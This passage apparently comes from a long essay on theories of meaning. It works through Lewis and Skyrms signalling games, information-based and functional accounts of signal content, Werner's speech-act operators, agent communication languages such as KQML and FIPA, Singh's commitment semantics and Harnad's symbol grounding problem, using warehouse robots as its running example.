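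Lewis assumed that the players were rational and knew a good deal about each other. The philosopher Brian Skyrms, who has worked on these games since the 1990s, showed that much simpler agents can arrive at the same conventions. *Reinforcement learning in signaling game* (Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès, 2011) describes one way they can learn them, using urns of coloured balls. The scout has an urn for each bay, starting with one red ball and one blue ball. The carrier has an urn for each colour of light, starting with one ball marked 1 and one marked 2. When the scout sees a crate, it draws a ball from the urn for that bay and flashes that colour. The carrier draws a ball from the urn for that colour and drives to the bay marked on the ball. Both robots then put their balls back. If the carrier has found the crate, each robot also adds another ball of the same kind to the urn it used.

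Suppose that in the first round the crate is in bay 1, the scout draws red and the carrier draws 1. The scout's urn for bay 1 now holds two red balls and one blue, and the carrier's urn for red holds two 1s and one 2. If the next crate is also in bay 1, the chance of success is 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 11/18, or about 61%. If it is in bay 2, the chance is 1/2 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 5/12, or about 42%, because the carrier is now more likely to choose bay 1 when it sees red, and the scout still draws red half the time for bay 2. The average is about 51%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. But successes accumulate, and Argiento, Pemantle, Skyrms and Volkov proved in 2009 that in this game the urns converge to a signalling system with probability one. Which of the two systems the robots reach depends on chance in the early rounds.

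Skyrms (2008) gets a similar result from natural selection in *Signals*. In his model, the share of a population that follows a given rule grows when the rule's payoff is above the population average and shrinks when it is below. With two equally likely states, almost every starting mixture evolves into one of the signalling systems.

The result is less secure in other games. If nine crates in ten are in bay 1, a carrier that always drives there succeeds 90% of the time without looking at the light, so the scout's choice of signal makes little difference to the outcome. Skyrms shows in *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games* that populations can then settle into a state where the signals carry no information, and that this becomes more likely as the probabilities become more unequal. With three states and three signals, the scout may use one signal for two of the states and the other two signals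 as synonyms for the third. The carrier is then right two-thirds of the time. Hu and colleagues proved that urn learning has some chance of ending in an arrangement like this. The chance seems small for evolving populations when the three states are equally likely. Martínez cites trials in *Deception as Cooperation* in which just under 5% of starting points failed to reach a signalling system.

Unlike the speakers in Kripke's chains, the robots with urns don't need to intend to use a signal as others have used it. If red comes to stand for bay 1, the history of rewards has fixed the referent, and nobody had to introduce the signal or describe the bay.

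But the lights are much simpler than the ten-bit message about crate 17, in which each part had a referent. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) finds that receivers in the standard models do not interpret such messages part by part, even when senders compose them that way. A receiver that loses what it learned from one part also loses what it learned from the other. The paper proposes two receivers that avoid this problem, one that learns only from the separate parts and one that learns from all the information available. So the basic game explains how a whole signal could acquire a referent, but answering Frege's question of how the referents of parts combine requires a richer model.

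### How much a signal shifts the odds

Skyrms proposed to replace vague questions about meaning with a measurement. A signal carries information about a state if it makes that state more or less probable. Its informational content is a list, or vector, with one entry for each state:

⟨ log₂[P(w1 | m) / P(w1)], log₂[P(w2 | m) / P(w2)] ⟩

Here P(w1) is the probability of w1 before the signal m, and P(w1 | m) is its probability given the signal. An entry of 1 means the probability has doubled, −1 means it has halved, and 0 means it has stayed the same.

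Suppose the scout's camera is faulty. The scout always flashes red when the crate is in bay 1, but it also flashes red a quarter of the time when the crate is in bay 2. Then:

P(red) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625

P(w1 | red) = 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8

P(w2 | red) = 0.125 / 0.625 = 0.2

The informational content of red is therefore ⟨log₂(0.8/0.5), log₂(0.2/0.5)⟩, or about ⟨0.68, −1.32⟩. To get the quantity of information, Skyrms averages the entries, weighting each by the probability of its state given the signal. This gives 0.8 × 0.68 + 0.2 × (−1.32), or about 0.28 bits. Blue is more informative because the scout flashes it only when the crate is in bay 2. Its vector is ⟨−∞, 1⟩, and it carries one bit. The four bits by which "crate 17 is in bay 4" narrowed down the arrangements of the warehouse are the same kind of quantity, calculated for a sender that never makes mistakes.

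Skyrms treats the philosopher's notion of a proposition as a special case. If a signal reduces the probability of some states to zero, its propositional content is that the world is in one of the remaining states. Blue therefore means that the crate is in bay 2. Red rules nothing out, so it has no propositional content, although a carrier that follows it will be right four times out of five.

Some later writers list only the probabilities after the signal, which for red are ⟨0.8, 0.2⟩. Artiga explains why in *Models, Information and Meaning*. A carrier deciding where to drive needs to know how likely the crate is to be in bay 1, but it is less clear why it would need to know how much the light has changed that likelihood.

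Signals also carry information about acts, and Skyrms measures it in the same way. Suppose the camera is working and the robots have reached the first signalling system. The probability that the crate is in bay 1 is 0.5 before the signal and 1 after a red flash. The probability that the carrier will drive to bay 1 also goes from 0.5 to 1. The two vectors are identical:

states: ⟨log₂(1/0.5), log₂(0/0.5)⟩ = ⟨1, −∞⟩

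acts: ⟨log₂(1/0.5), log₂(0/0.5)⟩ = ⟨1, −∞⟩

The measure therefore gives no reason to translate red as "the crate is in bay 1" rather than "drive to bay 1". With the faulty camera, the vectors differ. If the carrier always follows the light, red carries 0.68 bits about what the carrier will do and only 0.28 about where the crate is. But this is no reason to call red an order, because a reliable scout paired with a clumsy carrier would give the opposite result. A referentialist who wants red to mean the crate's location must appeal to something besides the probabilities, such as the fact that the scout sees the crate before flashing the light. Lewis separated reports from orders by which party has a choice to make, an idea that later models develop.

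### A full bit of misunderstanding

Both kinds of information can reach their maximum even when communication fails every time. *Towards a mathematical theory of meaningful communication* (Corominas-Murtra, Fortuny and Solé, 2010) describes a sender who has one signal for fire and another for water, and a receiver who decodes them the wrong way round. Information theorists measure such a link by its mutual information, the average amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. If fire and water are equally likely, there is one bit of uncertainty about what the sender saw. An observer who knew only the receiver's interpretation could tell what the sender saw, because the receiver always interprets the fire signal as "water" and the water signal as "fire". The mutual information is therefore one bit, the same as if the receiver were always right.

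To correct for this, Corominas-Murtra and colleagues count only the information that the receiver decodes as the event the sender encoded. They multiply each event's contribution to the mutual information by the probability that the receiver decodes that event correctly. Suppose the receiver gets each of the two events wrong with probability ε. The mutual information is 1 − H(ε), where H(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε). What they call the consistent information is (1 − ε)(1 − H(ε)):

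| Probability of error (ε) | Mutual information (bits) | Consistent information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The corrected measure fixes the extreme case, but it rises again from zero at ε = 0.5 to about 0.06 bits near ε = 0.85, so a receiver that is wrong 85% of the time scores higher than one that guesses. Corominas-Murtra and colleagues regard this as a by-product of combining low uncertainty with a small remaining chance of being right.

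The correction is the closest thing in this literature to a formula for the communication claim. But it assumes that the receiver's output is an event, such as fire, that can be compared with the event the sender saw. In Lewis's game the receiver's output is an act. Suppose the scout flashes red when the crate is in bay 1, and the carrier responds to red by driving to bay 2. The carrier fails every time if its job is to fetch the crate, but succeeds every time if its job is to put a second crate in the empty bay, even though the signals, movements and probabilities are the same. Whether the carrier has made a mistake therefore depends on what counts as success. Even when it fails, the game doesn't determine whether it misunderstood the light or understood it and drove to the wrong place.

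Martínez objects that Skyrms's measure leaves out payoffs, although they determine what is worth communicating. His alternative treats the sender and receiver as the encoder and decoder of a single channel, and measures the least information the channel must carry to keep errors below a given level. For the two bays, the standard formula gives 1 bit for no errors, about 0.53 bits for an error rate of 10%, and 0 bits for an error rate of 50%, which the carrier can achieve by guessing. Success above a certain rate therefore requires information, but as the swapped signals show, having enough of it doesn't guarantee success.

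### When the light is wrong

Birch, in *Propositional content in signalling systems*, proves that Skyrms's account can never count a signal as false, though that seems the natural description when the scout with the faulty camera flashes red and the crate is in bay 2. For red to mean that the crate is in bay 1, it has to rule out bay 2, so P(w2 | red) must be 0. But for red to be false on some occasion, the scout has to flash it at least once when the crate is in bay 2, so P(w2 | red) must be greater than 0. Vervet monkeys sometimes give their leopard call when they see a cheetah, so on this account the call can only have the true content that there is a leopard or a cheetah nearby.

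Birch rejects an obvious remedy, which is to let a signal rule out a state by making it very improbable. He takes his reasons from Fred Dretske, who based a theory of content on information in 1981. If a probability of 99% were enough, two independent signals could each carry their content while the conjunction of the two contents, at about 98%, fell short.

Birch's own suggestion is that a signal's content is the information it would carry at the separating equilibrium nearest to the population's actual behaviour. A separating equilibrium is a stable arrangement in which each state has its own signal. The behaviour of the scout with the faulty camera is close to the equilibrium in which red goes with bay 1 and blue with bay 2. At that equilibrium, red rules out bay 2. So red means that the crate is in bay 1, and the one red flash in five that the scout sends when the crate is in bay 2 is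 false.

Birch applies the idea to a game that biologists use to study begging. An animal is either needy or healthy. It can signal to a relative, which lowers its own fitness by c, and the relative can then give it some water, which lowers the relative's fitness by d. The water is worth more to a needy animal than to a healthy one. Because the two are related to degree r, the signaller also loses rd when the relative gives up the water. Suppose the water is worth 0.6 to a healthy animal, and that c = 0.3, d = 0.4 and r = 0.5. A healthy animal that begs successfully gains 0.6 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, so begging would not remain a reliable sign of need. The population can then settle into a mixture in which needy animals always beg and healthy ones sometimes do. If c were 0.4, the gain would disappear and honest signalling could be stable. The signal would mean "I am needy" in that nearby arrangement,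 so Birch takes it to mean the same in the mixed population, where healthy animals sometimes send it falsely.

Skyrms and Barrett (2019), in *Propositional content in signals*, object to Birch's account that the nearest separating equilibrium may be very different from what the signallers do. In the three-state arrangement, m1 covers w1 and w2, while m2 and m3 are synonyms for w3. Suppose the sender chooses m2 49% of the time in w3 and m3 51% of the time. The smallest change that would give each state its own signal is to reserve m3 for w3 and use m2 for w2. Birch's account therefore implies that m2 means w2, although the sender only uses m2 in w3.

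Skyrms and Barrett prefer to determine a signal's content from the situations in which sender and receiver want the same thing. Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* imitate the mating flash of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that respond. On this view, the flash gets its content from *Photinus* females who are ready to mate, so the predator's flash is false. They also think "wolf" would keep its meaning even if false alarms became more common than in the fable. Their own simulation suggests that this holds only up to a point. Agents with urns first learned an alarm signal, and the sender then learned to give false alarms when it could gain from them. Such opportunities arose in a quarter of the rounds. The sender succeeded in about 90% of them, and the signals usually kept their meanings. When opportunities were much more frequent, lying eventually undermined the signals.

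### Content from what keeps a signal in use

In *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017) base a signal's content on the states that help explain why sender and receiver keep using it. They call this functional content, and a signal has it only when some process such as learning or selection is holding the system at an equilibrium. Each party's baseline is what it would earn on average if the receiver ignored all signals and chose its best single act. A state counts towards a signal's content if the sender sometimes sends the signal in that state and both parties then earn more than their baselines. They weight each such state by its probability given the signal and by the size of the gain, then scale the weights to add up to one.

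One of their cases has three equally likely states but only two signals. Both parties receive the same payoffs:

| | a1 | a2 | a3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| w2 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| w3 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

At the best equilibrium, the sender uses m1 for both w1 and w2, and m2 for w3. The receiver responds to m1 with a1 and to m2 with a3. The average payoff is (7 + 4 + 10)/3 = 7. Without signals, the receiver does best by always choosing a3, which gives an average payoff of 12/3 = 4, compared with 11/3 for a1 or a2. The baseline is therefore 4. After m1, the players earn 7 in w1, which is above the baseline, and 4 in w2, which equals it. The informational content of m1 is therefore "w1 or w2", but its functional content is only w1.

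This result is sensitive to the payoffs. If a1 earned 4.1 in w2, the baseline would still be 4, but m1 would have the functional content "w1 or w2", with weights of about 0.97 and 0.03. The verbal summary changes while the weights hardly do, so the weights are more trustworthy. Under the original payoffs, m1 is also false whenever the sender uses it in w2, even though the two parties have the same interests and do as well as two signals allow. Shea and colleagues' definition therefore seems to produce false content here, although they say it first appears in a later example.

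The later example is more convincing. Males of high or low quality can display to females. Mating is worth 2 to any male, while to a female it is worth 2 with a high-quality male and 0 with a low-quality one. If she refuses, each gets 1. Displaying reduces a high-quality male's payoff by 1/4 and a low-quality male's by 1/2, and females accept half of the males who display. A low-quality male who displays gets 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 on average, the same as if he had not displayed, so he has no reason to display more or less often. At this equilibrium, half of the displays come from low-quality males, so the display rules out neither quality and has no propositional content on Skyrms's account. But both parties do better than they would without signals only when the male is of high quality. The display's functional content is therefore that the male is of high quality, and a low-quality male who displays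 and is accepted has deceived the female.

When the scout has a faulty camera, whether red has functional content depends on whether the scout could stop flashing red for bay 2. If it could, the robots are not at an equilibrium, and red has no functional content yet. If the camera is as good as the scout can get, the arrangement may be stable, in which case red means that the crate is in bay 1. On Birch's account, red has that meaning in both cases.

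This result only partly supports the referentialist. The signal's content can still be a state of the world, and the signal can now be false, which any serious account of reference has to allow. But the signal stands for that state because of its role in a successful practice, as a use theorist would have said.

### Who decides what the states are

The results of all these calculations depend on which states are listed, and can change even when the robots' behaviour does not. Suppose the faulty camera makes the scout flash red for half the crates in the left half of bay 2 and none in the right half. The scout still flashes red for a quarter of the crates in bay 2. But if the list has three states (bay 1, left half of bay 2, right half of bay 2), red rules out the right half. Its vector becomes about ⟨0.68, −0.32, −∞⟩, and it carries 0.48 bits instead of 0.28. Red now has a propositional content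 on Skyrms's account, where before it had none. And since two signals cannot separate three states, it no longer has an obvious nearest separating equilibrium for Birch to use.

Birch recognised this difficulty, which he called the partition problem, and admitted that he had no solution. Artiga divides it into two questions: how many states the model should contain, and what each should stand for. A modeller who includes three kinds of danger to vervets could define them as eagles, leopards and snakes, or as feathers, spotted fur and scaly skin. Artiga argues that any answer is a problem for the view that meaning is simply information. If the modeller is free to choose, the meaning of a monkey's call depends on the modeller, which is hard to believe. If a principle settles the choice, such as including only the states that affect the monkeys' survival, then that principle serves as a theory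 of meaning, and the information measure presupposes what it was supposed to explain.

The objection seems right about purely informational accounts. It seems weaker against functional content, which is not Artiga's main target, because payoffs are already part of the game. The carrier's success does not depend on which half of bay 2 the crate is in, which is a reason to treat the two halves as one state. Similarly, the robots get no payoff for reaching a pattern on the camera's sensor, which is a reason to take red to be about the crate rather than the pattern. Birch mentions individuating states by their payoffs, but points out that in nature payoffs may vary with very fine differences in the environment. This is less of a problem in a warehouse, where the owner decides what counts as a delivery.

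Artiga concludes that we can learn about meaning from the models even though they don't show what meaning is. He compares them with the MONIAC, a machine that Bill Phillips built to model the British economy with water flowing between tanks. Economists could learn from the machine without supposing that money is water. Isaac (2018) takes the opposite view. He holds that standard information theory already contains an adequate account of what signals mean, at least for what Grice called natural meaning, which depends on natural associations.

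Planer and Godfrey-Smith doubt that each signal has a single meaning. If a frog's visual system sends the same signal for flies and drifting specks, the signal's informational content is "fly or speck", but snapping succeeds only if there is a fly. They see no need to choose one of these as the meaning. Once we have described what the sender and receiver do, what they achieve by it and why the practice persists, they think nothing is left to explain. A referentialist can accept this for frogs and still want a single answer for a code that engineers have to document, but then the engineers' purposes determine which answer is right.

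They also point to a kind of communication that Lewis's original game leaves out. In that game, the receiver must match its act to a state that neither party controls. In other games, the payoffs depend on how the parties' acts fit together, as when two hunters can catch a stag only if both hunt it. A signal sent beforehand may then express what the sender intends to do, even if there is no independent state, such as the crate's location, for it to report.

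## Messages that change an agent's intentions: multi-agent theories since the 1980s

Two robots can agree about where everything is and still get in each other's way if neither knows what the other is about to do. In the 1980s this became a practical problem for researchers who built systems with several agents. Georgeff (1988), in *Communication and Interaction In Multi-Agent Planning*, starts with a separate plan for each agent and inserts messages into the plans so that the agents can synchronise their work and avoid harmful interactions.

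Eric Werner gave a general account of what such messages mean in two 1988 conference papers, *Toward a Theory of Communication and Cooperation for Multiagent Planning* and *A Formal Computational Semantics and Pragmatics of Speech Acts*, and in a longer chapter, *Cooperating Agents* (1989). The second conference paper came out of a German project to build a program that could hold a dialogue with its user. Werner restated the theory in *Conceptual Logical Foundations of Artificial Social Intelligence* (2025).

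### Ruling out rooms and ruling out plans

Werner describes the state of an agent as R = (I, S, V). I is the agent's information, the set of courses of events that could have happened as far as the agent knows. S is its intentional state, the set of strategies it might still follow. V holds its evaluations, for example a function that scores situations. An agent can also keep a record of another agent's state, so a robot can store what it thinks its partner's plans are.

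A message acts on this state as an operator, which takes the old state and returns a new one. Werner calls the operator the message's pragmatic meaning. In his own example, Dany hears that Sophie is in the kitchen. Suppose the flat has four rooms and Dany has no idea which one Sophie is in:

I = {kitchen, bedroom, study, hall}

Prag("Sophie is in the kitchen")(I) = {kitchen}

If the four rooms were equally likely and Dany believes the message, she gains two bits of information. If she suspects a joke, she still understands the message, but she keeps all four possibilities and records only that someone said it. In Werner's theory, the hearer first works out the change on a hypothetical copy of her state, and changes her actual state only if she accepts what she has heard.

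An order acts on S. Suppose a warehouse robot is holding a crate and has four plans open:

- take it to bay 1
- take it to bay 2
- take it to whichever of the two bays has the shorter queue
- stay put

The order "Put the crate in bay 1!" removes every plan that doesn't force the crate to end up in bay 1. A plan forces a result if the result comes about in every course of events consistent with the plan. Only the first plan remains, because the third would sometimes take the crate to bay 2. The only change to the robot's information is the added fact that the order arrived.

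Werner's 1988 formulas for more complex orders give odd results in this example. For an order containing "or", he keeps the plans that force one alternative and the plans that force the other. "Put the crate in bay 1 or bay 2!" then leaves only the first two plans, although a robot that chose the shorter queue would always obey. For an order containing "not", he removes the plans that the positive order would keep. "Don't put the crate in bay 1!" therefore removes the first plan but keeps the third, which may well put the crate there.

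The simplest repair is to apply the test to the whole sentence and keep every plan under which the sentence is true whatever happens. The order with "or" then leaves the first three plans, and the prohibition leaves only bay 2 and staying put. But in this version "or" and "not" affect the sentence's truth conditions, which fits Frege's view, and the operator only applies the result to the robot's plans. This suits a referentialist who already separates an utterance's content from its force. Even in Werner's original formulas, the robot must know what situation the sentence refers to before it can determine which plans to remove.

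### A definition of force

Werner still denies that the meaning of a sentence is its reference, since "Bring me a brick" and "You brought me a brick" may refer to the same action. He argues that we have to mention the hearer's mental states to explain how the two sentences differ in force, and a theory that does so is no longer purely referential.

Werner was also dissatisfied with speech act theorists' accounts of force. John Searle and Daniel Vanderveken had sorted speech acts by their point, their direction of fit, the state of mind they express and their content. Werner objects that the "point" of an order is just another name for its being an order. The speaker also doesn't have to want what he orders, since a general may send troops to war against his own wishes. That leaves direction of fit, but we learn little about orders from knowing that they are meant to change the world.

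He defines the force of a speech act as the set of parts of the speaker's and hearer's states that the act is meant to change. In the 2025 version, force is the part that the message mainly changes. An assertion mainly changes I, an order mainly changes S, and a remark like "I like that" mainly changes V. A promise changes the speaker's own intentions and the hearer's record of them.

This is more informative than an undefined label, and an engineer could build it. But it requires a receiver that keeps its information separate from its plans, which a very simple robot may not do. It also doesn't explain how the receiver recognises an order. The 1988 formulas apply the same interpretation to I if the sentence is an assertion and to S if it is a directive, so the robot has to know the force before it can compute the change. Werner's later notation marks strategic messages with an exclamation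 mark, which serves the same purpose as the extra bit in the warehouse code. An order and a plea are both meant to change the hearer's intentions, so the difference between them would have to come from something else, perhaps the parties' roles, which Werner also lets the operator depend on.

Werner credits Wittgenstein with seeing that information about the world can't account for everything language does, and he formalised some of Wittgenstein's language games to test his own theory. But he also argues that the meaning of a sentence is not the conditions for using it properly. "Attack!" and "Retreat!" are legitimate under the same condition, that the speaker has the authority to give the order, yet they mean different things. This argument works against theories that consider only when a speaker may say something, but not against a use theory that includes how hearers respond. Werner's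 operators are close to being a theory of that kind.

### The bear and the mammoth

Werner uses a story about early humans to show why agents need messages about intentions. Someone reports that a bear is coming towards the cave, and everyone runs away. The report only has to change what the hearers believe if they already have a strategy of running from bears. Killing a mammoth is harder, because the hunters have to do different things that fit together. Werner argues that reacting to reports about the world is not generally enough for this. He suggests that symbols at some point began to change hearers' strategies as well as their information, which made complex cooperation possible.

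The story is a thought experiment, and the words "in general" matter because a report would be enough for hunters who had rehearsed a plan for each place where a mammoth might turn up. "Mammoth at the ford" would send each of them to the right post, and the message would still be about the mammoth. But the best plan also depends on the hunters. If any of eight hunters may be too lame to run that day, the rehearsed plans have to cover 2⁸ = 256 cases for every place. It is easier for one hunter to see who has turned up and tell the others where to stand.

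Even this doesn't quite show that reports are insufficient. If all eight hunters knew who was lame and reasoned in the same way, each could work out the best arrangement and take up his post. They would get stuck only if two arrangements tied for best. A clean test of Werner's claim therefore needs a case in which everyone knows all the relevant facts and two arrangements still tie for best.

### Two robots and one crate

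Two robots, A and B, have to lift a crate from the same side, or it will tip over. The left and right sides are equally good. Both robots know this, and they know the crate's weight, its position and each other's position. Nobody has given them a rule for choosing a side. Each robot scores a point if they lift from the same side:

| | B lifts from the left | B lifts from the right |
|---|---|---|
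| A lifts from the left | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| A lifts from the right | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

If each robot independently picks a side at random, they match with probability ½ × ½ + ½ × ½ = ½. If they kept trying, they would need two attempts on average, but one time in eight the first three would all fail. Another report about the crate wouldn't help, since there is nothing left to report. In Werner's terms, each robot's I already contains only the actual situation, while its S still contains two plans.

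Now A sends the message "left". If both robots act on it, S shrinks to {left} for each of them and the lift succeeds. On Skyrms's measure, the message carries one bit about what A will do and one about what B will do, but no information about the crate.

The message has to settle both robots' plans. If "left" were only an order, B would go left while A still chose at random, and they would match half the time, as before. The same would happen if it were only a promise, because A would go left but B would ignore the message and choose at random. In the terms of Werner's 1988 paper, "left" has to be both a directive (an order) and a commissive (a promise).

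It also matters who speaks. If both robots send a random choice at the same moment, their choices will conflict half the time. They will then end up on different sides whether each sticks to its own choice or each gives way to the other's. A rule that the robot with the lower number decides would prevent this. A designer could instead install the rule "always lift from the left", which would make the message unnecessary, but the rule about who decides would also cover ties that the designer hadn't thought of, such as which of two equally good crates to lift first.

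### "Left" as a report of a plan

A referentialist can point out that "left" does refer to something, either a side of the crate or the action of lifting from that side. The robots need to share this referent, because if they faced each other and each used its own left, they would go to opposite sides every time. But, as with the builders' "Slab!", the referent alone doesn't explain what B does when it receives the word.

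A better reply is that the message reports a fact about A. It means that A plans to lift from the left. This fact wasn't in the list of things both robots knew, and once B learns it, B can work out the rest. On this view, the example shows only that facts about the world include facts about the agents in it.

A variation on the example supports this reply. Suppose the robots must carry a long beam, one at each end. A again sends "left", but this time B should go to the right. An order to go left would send B to the wrong end. If "left" instead reports A's plan, it means the same thing in both jobs, and B responds differently because the job is different. Reporting plans is more flexible than giving orders when agents can work out their own best action from a partner's plan. Later experiments with neural networks have compared sending plans with sending observations.

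Timing is a harder problem for the reply. Suppose A has no plan yet, picks the word "left" at random, sends it, and then goes left. The lift succeeds, although A had no plan to report when it sent the message. Or suppose A plans to go left, says so, and changes its mind while B is driving over. The lift fails, even though the message was true when A sent it. Success seems to depend on what A does afterwards, not on whether the message was true at the time.

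A referentialist could read "left" as a forecast of what A will do, true in the first case and false in the second. This reading fits the results and gives the message the right content, but it doesn't explain why A should now keep to what it sent. If A sends "left" and then goes right, the mistake is in what A did, as it was for Anscombe's shopper who bought margarine.

The content also does not explain why B changes its plans. Learning that A will go left gives B new information, but B changes its plans only because it wants to lift the crate and takes A's choice as settled. If B thought A was still waiting to see what B would do, it could believe the report and still be no closer to a decision.

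### Messages defined by belief and intention

While Werner was developing his theory, other researchers were designing languages for programs to use, and they wanted to define what messages meant as well as their format. In *Research Directions in Agent Communication*, Chopra, Artikis and colleagues (2013) see this interest in meaning as distinguishing the field from traditional distributed computing.

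The first widely known language of this kind was KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language, which a group funded partly by the US defence research agency DARPA began developing in 1990. In *Specification of the KQML Agent-Communication Language*, Finin, Weber and colleagues (1993) treat every agent as if it stored beliefs and goals, however its program actually works. The sender chooses a message type and adds content, a format that matches the division between force and content in speech act theory. In one of their examples, an agent sends "achieve" with the content that the torque of motor 1 has a certain value. The receiver adjusts the motor and may then send back "tell" with exactly the same content.

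In KQML, Finin and colleagues define each message by what it implies about the sender. "Tell" means the content is among the sender's beliefs, and "achieve" means the sender wants the receiver to want to make the content true. Werner instead defines messages by their effect on the receiver. Finin's group avoided this because agents may have conflicting aims, and the group wanted the receiver to remain free to decide what to do.

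The 1993 draft gave most of these definitions in ordinary English. Labrou and Finin, in *Semantics and Conversations for an Agent Communication Language*, later stated them as conditions on both agents. Before A tells B something, A must believe it and must know that B wants to know about it. Afterwards, B knows that A believes it, but B doesn't have to believe it too. Read strictly, the requirement that A know what B wants to know about would rule out Werner's warning about the bear, unless the people in the cave had already indicated that they wanted to hear about bears.

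A second language came from the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, or FIPA, an association of companies and universities registered in Geneva. In its library of message types, FIPA (2002) gives each type a precondition and a "rational effect", which is the result that would give an agent a reason to send the message. For agent i to inform agent j that φ:

precondition: Bᵢφ ∧ ¬Bᵢ(Bifⱼφ ∨ Uifⱼφ)

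rational effect: Bⱼφ

Bᵢφ means that i believes φ. Bifⱼφ means that j believes either φ or its negation, and Uifⱼφ means that j is unsure but thinks one of them more likely. So the sender must believe what it says and must not think that the receiver already has a view on it. The rational effect is that the receiver comes to believe it or, for a request, that the receiver has done the action. The sender can't count on either effect, since the receiver may distrust it or be busy with something else.

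FIPA's industrial standard supports the referentialist's reply about "left", because it defines "agree" as informing someone of an intention. In its example, one agent asks another to deliver a box to a certain location, and the second agrees. Formally, the second agent has only informed the first that it intends to deliver the box. FIPA treats accepting a proposal in the same way.

But FIPA kept the request as a basic message type alongside "inform" instead of reducing every message to a report. Its definition of "cancel" shows that an order is hard to replace with a report, because even a perfectly clear report of the sender's intentions leaves open what the receiver should do. An agent that cancels a request informs the receiver that it no longer intends the receiver to do the action. FIPA warns that this is not the same as telling the receiver to stop, which takes a new request.

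It may be possible to explain orders using more basic principles. Cohen and Levesque (1988), in *Rational Interaction As The Basis For Communication*, derive Searle's conditions on requests from a formal theory of intention and rational action. They conclude that agents don't need requests as a basic category, and don't even need to recognise a request as one. This would suit a referentialist who wants to explain the rest of communication by agents' rationality. But the derivation also relies on a theory of imperatives, so it doesn't start from reference and rationality alone.

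### Intentions that nobody can check

Suppose a supplier's robot informs a customer's robot that crate 17 is in bay 4, but the crate isn't there. Under FIPA's definition, whether the supplier's robot used "inform" correctly depends on whether it believed what it sent. The customer can't determine that from the messages or by checking the bay. FIPA acknowledges that it hasn't solved the problem of testing whether an agent conforms to its definitions. It also leaves aside agents that have reasons to be insincere, such as protecting confidential information.

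In *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, the computer scientist Munindar Singh argues that it is a mistake to define messages by what agents believe and intend, because communication is public and beliefs and intentions are private. Someone who raises a hand at an auction has made a bid, whatever she meant by it, and someone who presses "submit" in an online shop has authorised the payment. In practice, nobody can inspect all the programs when agents come from different companies, and Singh adds that even complete knowledge of a program may not determine what the agent believes or intends.

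He doesn't want to fall back on rules about which message may follow which. Such rules might allow "agree" or "refuse" after "request", but they would work just as well if the designers replaced the three names with arbitrary tokens. So any theory of meaning, including the use theory, needs more to rest on than the order in which agents send their messages.

Singh proposes to define messages by the commitments they create. A commitment has a debtor, who is bound by it, and a creditor, to whom it is owed, and it holds within some group:

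| Message from x to y | Main commitment |
|---|---|
| inform that p | x is committed to y that p is true |
| promise that p | x is committed to y that p will come about |
| request that p | y is committed to x that p will come about |

Singh accepts that the receiver of a request usually has to agree before it is bound, unless its role in the group already obliges it to take requests from the sender. The entry for requests therefore looks too strong, since it seems to let any robot bind another just by sending it a message. Beliefs still matter in his account, because an agent that informs another is also committed to being sincere, even if nobody can check.

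This handles the timing problem in the lifting example well. If "left" is a promise, A is committed from the moment it sends the message, whether it had a plan beforehand or chose the word at random. If A then goes to the right, a copy of the message and a photograph of the crate are enough to show that A has broken its commitment.

Singh also thinks that all messages can be phrased as declarations. In his course slides, *Service-Oriented Computing* (2018), "send me these socks" becomes "I request that you send me these socks". The slides describe a declaration as creating a fact, not merely reporting one. A referentialist might welcome the longer sentence because it looks like a statement with a truth condition, but it is true because the sender has used it to make a request, so its truth can't explain the request.

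The objection is weaker against Werner when one firm owns the robots. He deliberately avoided the word "belief" and allowed S to be any state that controls what an agent does. In a warehouse where one firm wrote both programs, an engineer can open the file in which a robot stores its next route. Singh's claim that a program doesn't settle what an agent intends seems too strong for such a robot. It is much more plausible for a program that has no such file or belongs to somebody else.

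Even with commitments, A's program has to turn its promise into a plan, and B's has to take the promise into account, so the designer still needs something like S. Werner's theory describes what happens inside an agent that has understood a message, while Singh's describes what others can hold the agent to.

Werner's theory also needs a public standard. He allows the same message to have different operators in different agents, Prag_A(α) ≠ Prag_B(α), and uses this to explain misunderstanding. The formula covers both the robots that numbered the crates from 0 and from 1 and the assistant who writes down "five slabs" when he should be fetching them. But it shows only that two agents differ, not which of them is wrong. In 1988 Werner had said that the meaning of a message is the effect it is supposed to have on an ideal hearer who accepts it. The word "supposed" brings in a convention that neither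 robot's program contains. Singh's theory needs reference, because nobody can tell whether A has kept its promise without knowing which side of the crate is the left.

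## Robots and simulated creatures, 1990 to 2008: tying symbols to things and to actions

Most multi-agent systems of the 1980s and 1990s relied on people to know what their symbols referred to. For example, a designer might write a table linking the code 17 to a crate, and an engineer reading the log would know what the code stood for. Researchers now use the term "symbol grounding" for connecting an artificial system's symbols to the world without relying on a human interpreter. The earliest well-known proposal was largely referential, while later ones started from conversation, movement or survival.

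### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the psychologist Stevan Harnad asks readers to imagine learning Chinese from only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Each entry defines unknown characters with other unknown characters, so looking them up never leads to a meaning. A codebreaker might still succeed, because she already speaks a language and knows about the world. Someone learning a first language this way would have nothing to start from, and Harnad thinks a program that only manipulates symbols has the same problem.

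He takes support from John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment from 1980. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines following a program's rules by hand so well that Chinese readers take his answers for a native speaker's. He would still not understand Chinese, and Searle concludes that a computer running the program would not either. The symbols mean something to the people who read them, as the words in a book do. A warehouse database has the same problem. The record for crate 17 may contain "glassware", which points to "fragile", which points to "stack on top", but these entries are linked only to one another until a scanner connects the record to the crate.

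Harnad thinks that picking out the things a symbol refers to is almost as hard a problem as cognition itself. He therefore objects to the common reply that symbols get their meaning once someone connects the system to the world in the right way, because it leaves out nearly everything that needs explaining.

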